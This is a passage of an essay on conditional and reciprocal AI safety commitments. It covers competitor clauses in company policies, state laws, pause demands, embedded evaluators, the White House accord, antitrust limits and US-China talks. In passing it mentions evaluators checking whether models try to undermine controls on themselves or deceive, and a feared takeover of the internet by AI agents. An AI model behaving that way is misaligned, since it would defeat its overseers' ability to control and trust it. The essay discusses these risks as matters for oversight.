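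OpenAI's third condition makes roughly this distinction. Read strictly, it would let OpenAI relax a safeguard against misuse if that safeguard no longer stops anyone, but not one that prevents OpenAI's own accidents. Anthropic's appendix has no such rule, although Anthropic's risk reports must assess each kind of threat separately.

Safety measures can put a company at a disadvantage if its competitors don't adopt them. OpenAI's new monitoring of its most capable models takes up about 20 per cent of computing power, Constantin reports, and a competitor without it could use that power to train its models. OpenAI has also complained that it put itself at a competitive disadvantage by suspending training of its most capable models without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη*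 (2026).

A company that shows such restraint may also lose its influence, though this is less certain. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which competitors copy responsible practices to avoid losing staff and customers. He thinks this works best for the leading company but still works to some extent for others. If so, a company that falls a few months behind would lose only some of its influence.

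Anthropic has held back without waiting for others. It delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. It also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Amodei described the training delay as voluntary and not a response to any incident. The delay shows that even a frontier company can hold back alone for some weeks, but not that it could do so for a year.

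Critics want companies to separate their objections to pausing alone from their objections to pausing at all. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz asks Dario Amodei to state whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. His position is only partly conditional on what others do, because he also argues that AI has great benefits and can be built safely, and those reasons would still apply if everyone else paused.

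### How one departure can release three companies

Downward conditions, which let a company relax its safeguards when competitors' safeguards are weaker, can cause relaxation to spread from one company to another. Suppose companies A, B and C all have safeguards that experts would score at 8 out of 10. A and B treat a competitor's safeguards as comparable if they score no more than two points below their own. B may relax its safeguards if one competitor falls short of this, but A may do so only if both do. C, which has made no promise, drops to 2. B may then relax its safeguards, and if B's score falls below 6, A may relax its safeguards too.

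C's move releases B but not A, which still has one careful competitor. If B then lowers its standards far enough, A has two careless competitors and may relax as well. How far A and B can lower their standards depends on the minimum in their policies.

| Minimum that A and B must keep | C | Lowest score for B | Lowest score for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| At least one point above every careless competitor | 2 | 3 | 4 |
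| 6 points | 2 | 6 | 8 |

If the minimum is set relative to competitors, A and B stay safer than C, but how low they can go still depends largely on C. If C dropped to 0, B could drop to 1 and A to 2. If the minimum is fixed at 6, B can't drop below that, so its safeguards stay comparable to A's. A then has only one careless competitor and must stay at 8.

OpenAI's fourth condition sets a relative minimum, while Anthropic's current plan includes something closer to a fixed one for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic promises to keep its existing protections, or stronger ones, against people with basic technical training, whatever competitors do. But it can still change the policy if the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose a change and the board approves it after consulting the Trust.

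Requiring advance notice constrains a company less than requiring a minimum level of safeguards. If B had to announce its plan 60 days in advance, C might restore its safeguards to keep B from relaxing its own. But C might just as easily keep its advantage for those 60 days, and B could then relax its safeguards as far as it could have without the notice requirement. The delay would be more useful in giving a government time to step in, or A's staff time to argue against following B. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic guarantees such a period. OpenAI promises to acknowledge an adjustment but does not specify how long beforehand, and Anthropic may publish a new policy on the day it takes effect.

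### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turns some of these voluntary policies into legal duties. A developer that trains very large models and has annual revenue above $500 million must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law lists the subjects the framework must cover, such as how the developer assesses dangerous capabilities and applies safeguards, but lets the developer choose the safeguards.

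This approach does not rule out a clause about competitors. If a framework allowed a company to relax its safeguards when a competitor had none, a company that did so under the stated conditions would be following its framework. The law would matter more if the company ignored those conditions. For example, if OpenAI's four conditions were part of its legal framework and it relaxed its safeguards in secret, it would be breaking the law as well as its own promise.

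A company whose safety policy has no clause about competitors can add one. SB 53 requires the company to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days of making it, so the public may learn of the change only afterwards.

Anthropic and OpenAI keep their legal frameworks separate from their main policies. A footnote in Anthropic's policy refers to "separate compliance frameworks" for laws such as California's SB 53. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, while its Preparedness Framework describes the company's own approach, including practices that go beyond legal requirements. OpenAI adds that the two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently. The legal duty to follow a published framework may therefore not cover a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy.

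If a company promises a safeguard without exceptions in its legal framework, a competitor clause in its voluntary policy does not excuse it from keeping that safeguard. But a company that wants flexibility can put its weaker promises in the legal document and its stronger ones in the voluntary policy. Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint, accusing Anthropic of writing one document for the law and another "for real".

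SB 53 also partly covers voluntary policies, because it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that abandoned its safeguards while still advertising them could violate the law, whichever document described them. This gives the company a reason to announce that it is using a competitor clause, but no reason to keep the safeguards.

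New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Legislators amended it to follow California's law closely, so it also relies on frameworks that companies write themselves. California can fine a company up to $1 million for a violation, and New York can fine one up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. For companies with revenues in the billions, such fines would cost far less than a long delay to a new model.

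## Reciprocal offers among AI companies and between governments

With a competitor clause in its policy, a company responds to other companies without asking them for anything. AI companies and governments have also made safety promises to each other, sometimes jointly and sometimes in reply to a rival's offer. Hardly any of these promises specify what happens if the other side breaks its own.

### The Seoul commitments

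In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They included OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Each promised to publish a framework for managing severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each company would set its own threshold for intolerable risk and decide how to stay below it. If no safeguard could keep a model below that threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model.

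Each company writes its own plan under a common heading, much as countries do under the Paris Agreement. The companies' promise was also unconditional, although OpenAI and Google DeepMind later included clauses about competitors in their published frameworks.

The review of AI companies' pledges is much weaker than the review of climate pledges. No official body collects the companies' frameworks, compares them or asks for a stronger version every five years. Several signatories missed the February deadline without any formal consequence. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, kept its own list and counted twelve companies with a published policy by the end of 2025.

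### Demands to pause if everyone else does

In September 2025, the activist Michaël Trazzi went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's office in London. He wanted its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to declare that the company would stop developing frontier models if the other major developers did too. In March 2026, protesters took the same demand to the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

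In January 2026, Hassabis gave something like the answer Trazzi wanted. Asked at the World Economic Forum in Davos whether he would support a pause if every other company and country joined, he said he thought so. Amodei suggested at the same forum that he and Hassabis could agree on a slower pace if they did not have to worry about China. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns xAI, was more doubtful that September. He thought research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

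The activists are asking for a participation threshold of 100 percent. A company that agrees takes very little risk, because it need not stop until all its competitors have promised to. But this also makes it easy to agree. Hassabis gave his answer in an interview, so it binds nobody, and he may never have to act on it.

A promise that could actually take effect would have to be more specific. For example:

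> For six months, we will not start a training run larger than our last one if, by 1 March, the other five companies promise the same and outside evaluators have access to check it.

This specifies the companies, the restraint, the date and the judge. It still leaves room for argument, because a company can make a model much more capable without a larger training run.

### The July letter and Amodei's three steps

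On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at first, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among the signatories.

The frontier lab employees who signed the open letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing AI development. Their reason was the free-rider problem, since every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. But they did not promise to slow down themselves, even if others did. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that they wanted governments to prepare for future coordination, not to change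 the pace immediately.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further on 12 September. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
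3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what others did. Amodei did not say how much Anthropic would slow down if OpenAI or Google slowed down too. In climate terms, he made an unconditional pledge and described the agreement he hoped for, but he left out the conditional pledge that might have connected them. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

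Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed the same day that the industry should pace frontier AI development, and promised that OpenAI would also bring in evaluators with employee-like access. Anthropic's offer prompted this matching promise, but neither company made its promise about evaluators conditional on the other's. Anthropic would still have owed the public its promise if OpenAI had done nothing.

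Hassabis also supported the proposal, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. A few days later, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. This shows that a company can delay a model alone, but not that it would keep doing so if the delays became long enough for it to lose customers.

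In November, Amodei moved further towards legislation by outlining a law with five elements, including embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, and a way to control the pace of all frontier AI development. A law would bind companies that had not joined voluntarily, so Anthropic would no longer have to wonder whether each competitor would match it.

### What the evaluators may see

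Anthropic began to carry out its promise within five weeks. On 15 October 2026, the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a METR team had started work and would publish its risk assessments. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They may publish without prior approval, apart from limited redactions of information such as customer data and some details of how the models are built.

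OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. The terms that two of them published are narrower than METR's at Anthropic:

- **Apollo Research** has six people working within OpenAI for four months. They examine whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or on later models, and they work under "scoped rules of access", according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
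- **Transluce** has staff on site for six weeks. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* limits their task to reviewing the company's own alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the programme looked much more restrictive than what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four teams seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

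In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that OpenAI has not met Altman's pledge. He notes that the company presented the pilots as fulfilling its promises under a White House accord, without mentioning what Altman had said on 12 September.

Altman promised to match "employee-like access", which nobody had defined, and Anthropic settled its own terms with METR only a month later. The EU's climate offer had a similar problem with the word "comparable". Outsiders can now compare OpenAI's terms with Anthropic's, and METR works with both companies. OpenAI has also agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the limits on its work. Outsiders therefore have a better basis for judging Altman's promise than they had for most Copenhagen pledges, but they can't make OpenAI widen the access.

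The evaluators' independence is another concern. Anthropic argues that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it for money. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that it and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* describes this, contrary to the announcement, as Anthropic paying Accenture $1 billion. Even so, Accenture has a large business interest in keeping the partnership going.

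### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business) signed a voluntary accord on what his administration calls "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight. At the signing, Zuckerberg stressed that the public needs to be confident the technology works as intended. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force.

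The accord is a joint promise with no publicly stated condition. The administration has not said that one company may relax its controls if another fails to comply, or that the company that fails would face a penalty. The most likely sanction is that the government might regulate if it is dissatisfied with the companies, though Trump has generally opposed strict rules.

Outside auditors are supposed to provide the review, but each company chooses and pays its own, so it can look for a lenient one. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the arrangement a giant loophole and asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells such assessments and could gain from stricter requirements, but the conflict of interest she describes is real.

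By early December, the companies had yet to carry out much of the accord. They met administration officials on 3 December and agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They are to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

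| Offer | Does it depend on others? | Who reviews it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | No | No official body | Many frameworks published, several late |
| Pause if all others pause | Yes | Nobody named | Hassabis sympathetic, no joint pledge |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | No | METR and others | METR team at work since October |
| OpenAI's embedded evaluators | No, but it followed Anthropic's offer | Four organisations | Short pilots with limited access |
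| White House accord | No published condition | Auditors hired by each company, and its board | Deadlines set for December and January |

### How competition law limits agreements

Companies that agree to slow down together may break the law. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A pacing agreement could count as rivals restricting output or slowing innovation, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide from the law firm Holland & Knight.

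Regulators have acted before against companies that agreed to slow the development of a technology. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the largest American carmakers for agreeing to hold back pollution controls, and they settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. AI developers could argue that they would be slowing down to protect the public, whereas the carmakers were avoiding a cost, but American courts are wary of this defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because it kept buildings safe.

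A company remains free to slow down alone, as Anthropic has done. Companies may also lobby the government together, so the July letter was much less risky than a contract to slow down would have been.

Conditional announcements fall between these cases. In 2008 the chairman of U-Haul, a truck rental company, told investors on a public call that U-Haul would keep its higher prices for a while to see whether its rival Budget followed. The Federal Trade Commission treated this as part of an illegal invitation to collude, and U-Haul settled in 2010. A promise to delay a model if competitors do the same has a similar form, although it concerns safety rather than prices. A cautious lawyer might still advise a chief executive not to answer Trazzi's question.

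Existing antitrust exemptions only partly help. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects some joint research, mainly by making courts weigh its benefits and by limiting damages. The Act is more useful to companies that want to study safeguards together than to those that want to delay model releases. Holland & Knight therefore recommend involving the government and perhaps asking Congress for a specific safe harbour. Amodei also expects some forms of coordination to need government support.

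Critics think companies should not get such an exemption. The American Conservative argues that pacing would create a cartel that protects Anthropic and other established companies from new ones. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that the industry should regulate itself at all, and points out that Anthropic made its proposal while it was winning the race. The cartel objection is strongest against a private agreement, because incumbents would write its terms. A law that limited only the most capable models would harm small competitors less, unless it also required audits that only large companies could afford.

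### The dialogue between the United States and China

American and Chinese teams discussed AI during trade talks in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). After Trump met Xi Jinping in Washington later that month, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. China called the dialogue an "important pathway" (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026).

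Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out its aims before the two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The governments wanted to avoid misunderstandings, share good ways of testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control, and warn each other of serious incidents (Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). None of these aims requires either country to develop AI more slowly.

In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. Bessent announced the agreement the next day. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), China's news agency reported that Xi had called for the two countries to keep AI under human control. But *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither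 government had explained how the understanding would work.

The Shenzhen meeting fell within the November deadline, and Bessent had said it would advance the dialogue. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* describes the military agreement and American limits on chip sales but mentions no separate session of the dialogue, so it is unclear whether the promised exchange went further than that.

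The military promise resembles the climate targets that Obama and Xi announced together in 2014. Each country states what it will do, and neither reserves a right to stop if the other does. The promise also follows a narrower statement from November 2024, in which Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Such promises are much harder to check than an emissions target, because a foreign government can't see whether a person approved a strike or merely pressed the button for one that a computer had chosen.

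Neither president made a conditional offer to slow AI development. Trump came closest after Shenzhen, when he said both countries wanted "moderate regulations" and would work on them together (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). But he did not name any rules that the United States would adopt if China did too. He also told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". Bessent argued that American laboratories had to stay ahead because they were the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. This argument makes the speed of American development depend on China, but it includes no offer to slow down if China does.

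China's public reaction to Amodei's essay was also hostile. Alberto reports that the state-run *Global Times* called his proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. China's government has some reason to be suspicious, since Amodei wants to keep restricting China's access to chips while asking it to cooperate on safety.

### Treaties and pauses triggered by dangerous models

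Other proposals call for restraint when a model proves dangerous. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, describes one in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails a test, its developer pauses certain work and notifies the others, which pause related work too. They then study the danger, add safeguards, and resume only when they meet agreed safety thresholds.

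Companies could run this scheme voluntarily, under a contract, through a shared auditor with the power to call a pause, or because a law requires it. Alaga and Schuett warn that the first three could violate competition rules.

Unlike an ordinary if-then commitment, this scheme is reciprocal. When a developer finds a danger in its own model and has to stop, its rivals must stop too, so it has less to lose by reporting the failure. But a company that has fallen behind might welcome a failed test, since it would also stop the leader. The companies would need an outsider to confirm failures and a narrow definition of "related work".

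Otto Barten, who runs the Existential Risk Observatory, proposed a "conditional AI safety treaty" in 2024 and developed it with Rebecca Scholefield and Samuel Martin the following year. Under the treaty, governments would require audits of models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and a network of AI safety institutes could order a pause if the risk was unacceptable.

The condition in this treaty depends on how dangerous AI is rather than on how rivals behave. Its supporters hope that governments which disagree about the danger can still agree now on what to do if it appears. A government that expects no danger loses little by signing. But the institutes would need to recognise the danger in time and persuade governments to stop a model they had just invested heavily in.

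A stricter treaty could begin with a halt and allow development only after someone had shown that it was safe. As with upward and downward conditions, the two designs differ most when the evidence is uncertain, because only Barten's treaty would then let development continue.

### Which game AI developers are playing

The safeguards these proposals need depend on why developers race. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each lab does better by racing whatever the others do.

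*Racing to the Precipice*, an early model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, leads to a similarly pessimistic result. In it, several teams compete to build a powerful AI first, and each can speed up by taking less care. Adding teams can raise the risk of disaster. So can telling teams more about each other's capabilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind may take risks to catch up. This suggests that evaluators should disclose more about a company's safeguards than about how far its latest model has advanced.

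In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that governments racing to build superintelligence are in an assurance game rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Each government should prefer mutual restraint to winning, and they race only because they don't trust each other. Katzke and Futerman reason that a technology powerful enough to give one country a decisive advantage would also be powerful enough to escape that country's control or provoke a war.

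Whether a side is tempted to cheat depends on how likely it thinks a disaster is. Suppose restraint by both sides is worth 4 to each, while a side that races alone gets 8 if all goes well and 0 if there is a disaster. With a 20 per cent chance of disaster, racing alone is worth 6.4 on average, so cheating is tempting. The temptation disappears when the chance reaches 50 per cent. At 60 per cent, racing alone is worth only 3.2 on average, so a side that trusts its partner should stay restrained.

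Two developers in the same race can therefore have different incentives if they disagree about the risk. One that puts the risk at 60 per cent might sincerely promise to pause if the other does, while one that puts it at 20 per cent has a reason to agree and then break the agreement. If Katzke and Futerman are right, better evidence of danger could do more for cooperation than any penalty, but it would have to persuade even the most optimistic developer.

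In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argue that developers cooperate more easily when they trust each other, share the gains from cooperation, lose little if a partner cheats, gain little by cheating themselves, and share the harm if cooperation fails. Policy can change several of these conditions, so developers' incentives are not entirely fixed.

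### Where AI differs from climate change

AI has far fewer important actors than climate policy. The White House needed six companies for its accord, while the Paris Agreement needed nearly every country. If each of six companies has a 90 per cent chance of getting a deal past its board, the chance that all six succeed is 53 per cent. With ten companies, it falls to 35 per cent. Collective reciprocity is also more plausible in a group this small, because each company knows that its departure could end the deal. The number of important actors may grow, though, because companies that publish their models' weights let others build on them, and Chinese developers are outside the accord.

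The private gain from going ahead is much larger in AI than in climate. A country that burns more coal gets somewhat cheaper energy, but an AI company that races ahead might dominate a new industry. Karpf notes that Anthropic has been telling investors about a potential $30 trillion market. Companies have reason to overstate such markets, but even a small share of that sum would make a long delay very expensive. Much of the harm from an accident or an attack would fall on other people.

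Restraint is also harder to observe in AI than in climate. Outsiders can estimate a country's emissions from the fuel it burns, but an AI company's most important work may be a new training method that only its staff know about. Satellites can help locate large data centres but can't show what the computers inside are doing. Anthropic describes information about its computing and training as commercially sensitive, and wants evaluators to see what it can't publish. Partners in an AI agreement therefore have to rely on evaluators to tell them whether a condition has been met.

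A paused AI company's threat to resume is easy to believe, unlike an EU threat to cut emissions by less. Investors and customers would be urging the company to start again, and it could do so quickly because it would still own its computers and employ its researchers.

But resuming is only useful as a punishment if the cheat has not already gained a lasting lead. It also brings back the danger that the pause was meant to reduce. And, as in the ten-country case, others may not be able to tell punishment from ordinary racing, so a company that wanted to resume anyway might accuse a competitor on weak evidence.

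### How quickly cheating must come to light

The delay formula shows how these differences affect review. With the payoffs used earlier, restraint holds if δᴸ is at least 1/4 when cheating pays 5, or at least 2/3 when it pays 10. (L is the delay before the partner responds, and δ the weight given to the next period.)

A government that discounts the future at 5 per cent a year has a δ of about 0.95. With a five-year review, δᴸ is 0.77, enough to pass both tests. If official data take another four years to arrive, δᴸ falls to 0.63, just below what is needed when cheating yields 10. A five-year cycle can therefore be fast enough for slow-moving problems like climate change, provided governments stay in office long enough to care and the data do not arrive too late.

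In a race between AI developers, the biggest reason to discount the future may be that the race could end before anyone responds. With L in months and a fixed chance each month that the race ends, the table gives the longest delay, in whole months, at which restraint still holds.

| Chance each month that the race is decided | Longest delay if cheating pays 5 | Longest delay if cheating pays 10 |
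|---|---|---|
| 2% | 68 months | 20 months |
| 5% | 27 months | 7 months |
| 10% | 13 months | 3 months |

A five-year (60-month) review works only in the mildest of these six cases. At 10 per cent a month, the race lasts ten months on average. Amodei worried that a swarm of AI agents could take over much of the internet within a similar period, six to twelve months, although he was predicting a danger rather than the end of a race.

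The table is also too optimistic because it assumes that cheating does not help a company win when the race is decided. If cheating does help, the partner must respond even sooner.

Review in AI is already faster than in climate policy. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and Transluce's pilot at OpenAI lasts six weeks. But Apollo's pilot lasts four months, so a finding published only at the end would come too late in the hardest case. Permanent evaluators could notice a forbidden training run within days. To support a reciprocal deal, they would also need permission to tell the other companies at once, not just the right to publish a report.

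### What could take the place of climate finance

Poor countries can promise larger emissions cuts in return for money. An AI company or government might similarly accept more restraint if others paid part of the cost, but the payment would have to suit competitors racing to develop AI.

Paying for safeguards is the simplest option. A fund like the Montreal Protocol's could pay for the extra computing power that safety monitoring needs. This could help a smaller developer that wants better safeguards but can't afford them. It would do less for a company near the front of AI development, because money doesn't make up for months of delay.

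Sharing knowledge requires even less sacrifice. Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods with China would help both countries, and a company that learns a better safeguard from a rival can adopt it without falling behind. But some methods for testing dangerous capabilities could also help someone produce those capabilities, so governments could not share everything.

To compensate a leading company for waiting, its rivals would have to share their profits from AI with it. They could, for instance, give it a stake in their future revenue, so that it would lose less if they overtook it during a pause. Companies could not easily arrange this among themselves, because competition authorities would probably object to rivals sharing revenue and agreeing to slow down.

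For China, the most valuable thing the United States controls is advanced chips. Washington could offer to sell more of them if China accepted inspections and limits on its largest models. But the chips that run a safe model can also train a dangerous one, whereas a grant for solar panels doesn't help a country build coal plants. The offer might also be worth less than it seems, since Bessent says China has ordered few of the H200 chips it may already buy with a licence.

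Renting out computing power would avoid part of the first problem. A chip that has reached China is hard to take back, while an American company can cut off a customer's remote access the day an inspector reports a violation. The United States would then have a benefit it could withdraw from the offender alone. Climate negotiators have mostly had to look to trade for such a benefit. But China would have to let its most important AI work depend on American goodwill. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved in the opposite direction by further restricting China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad.
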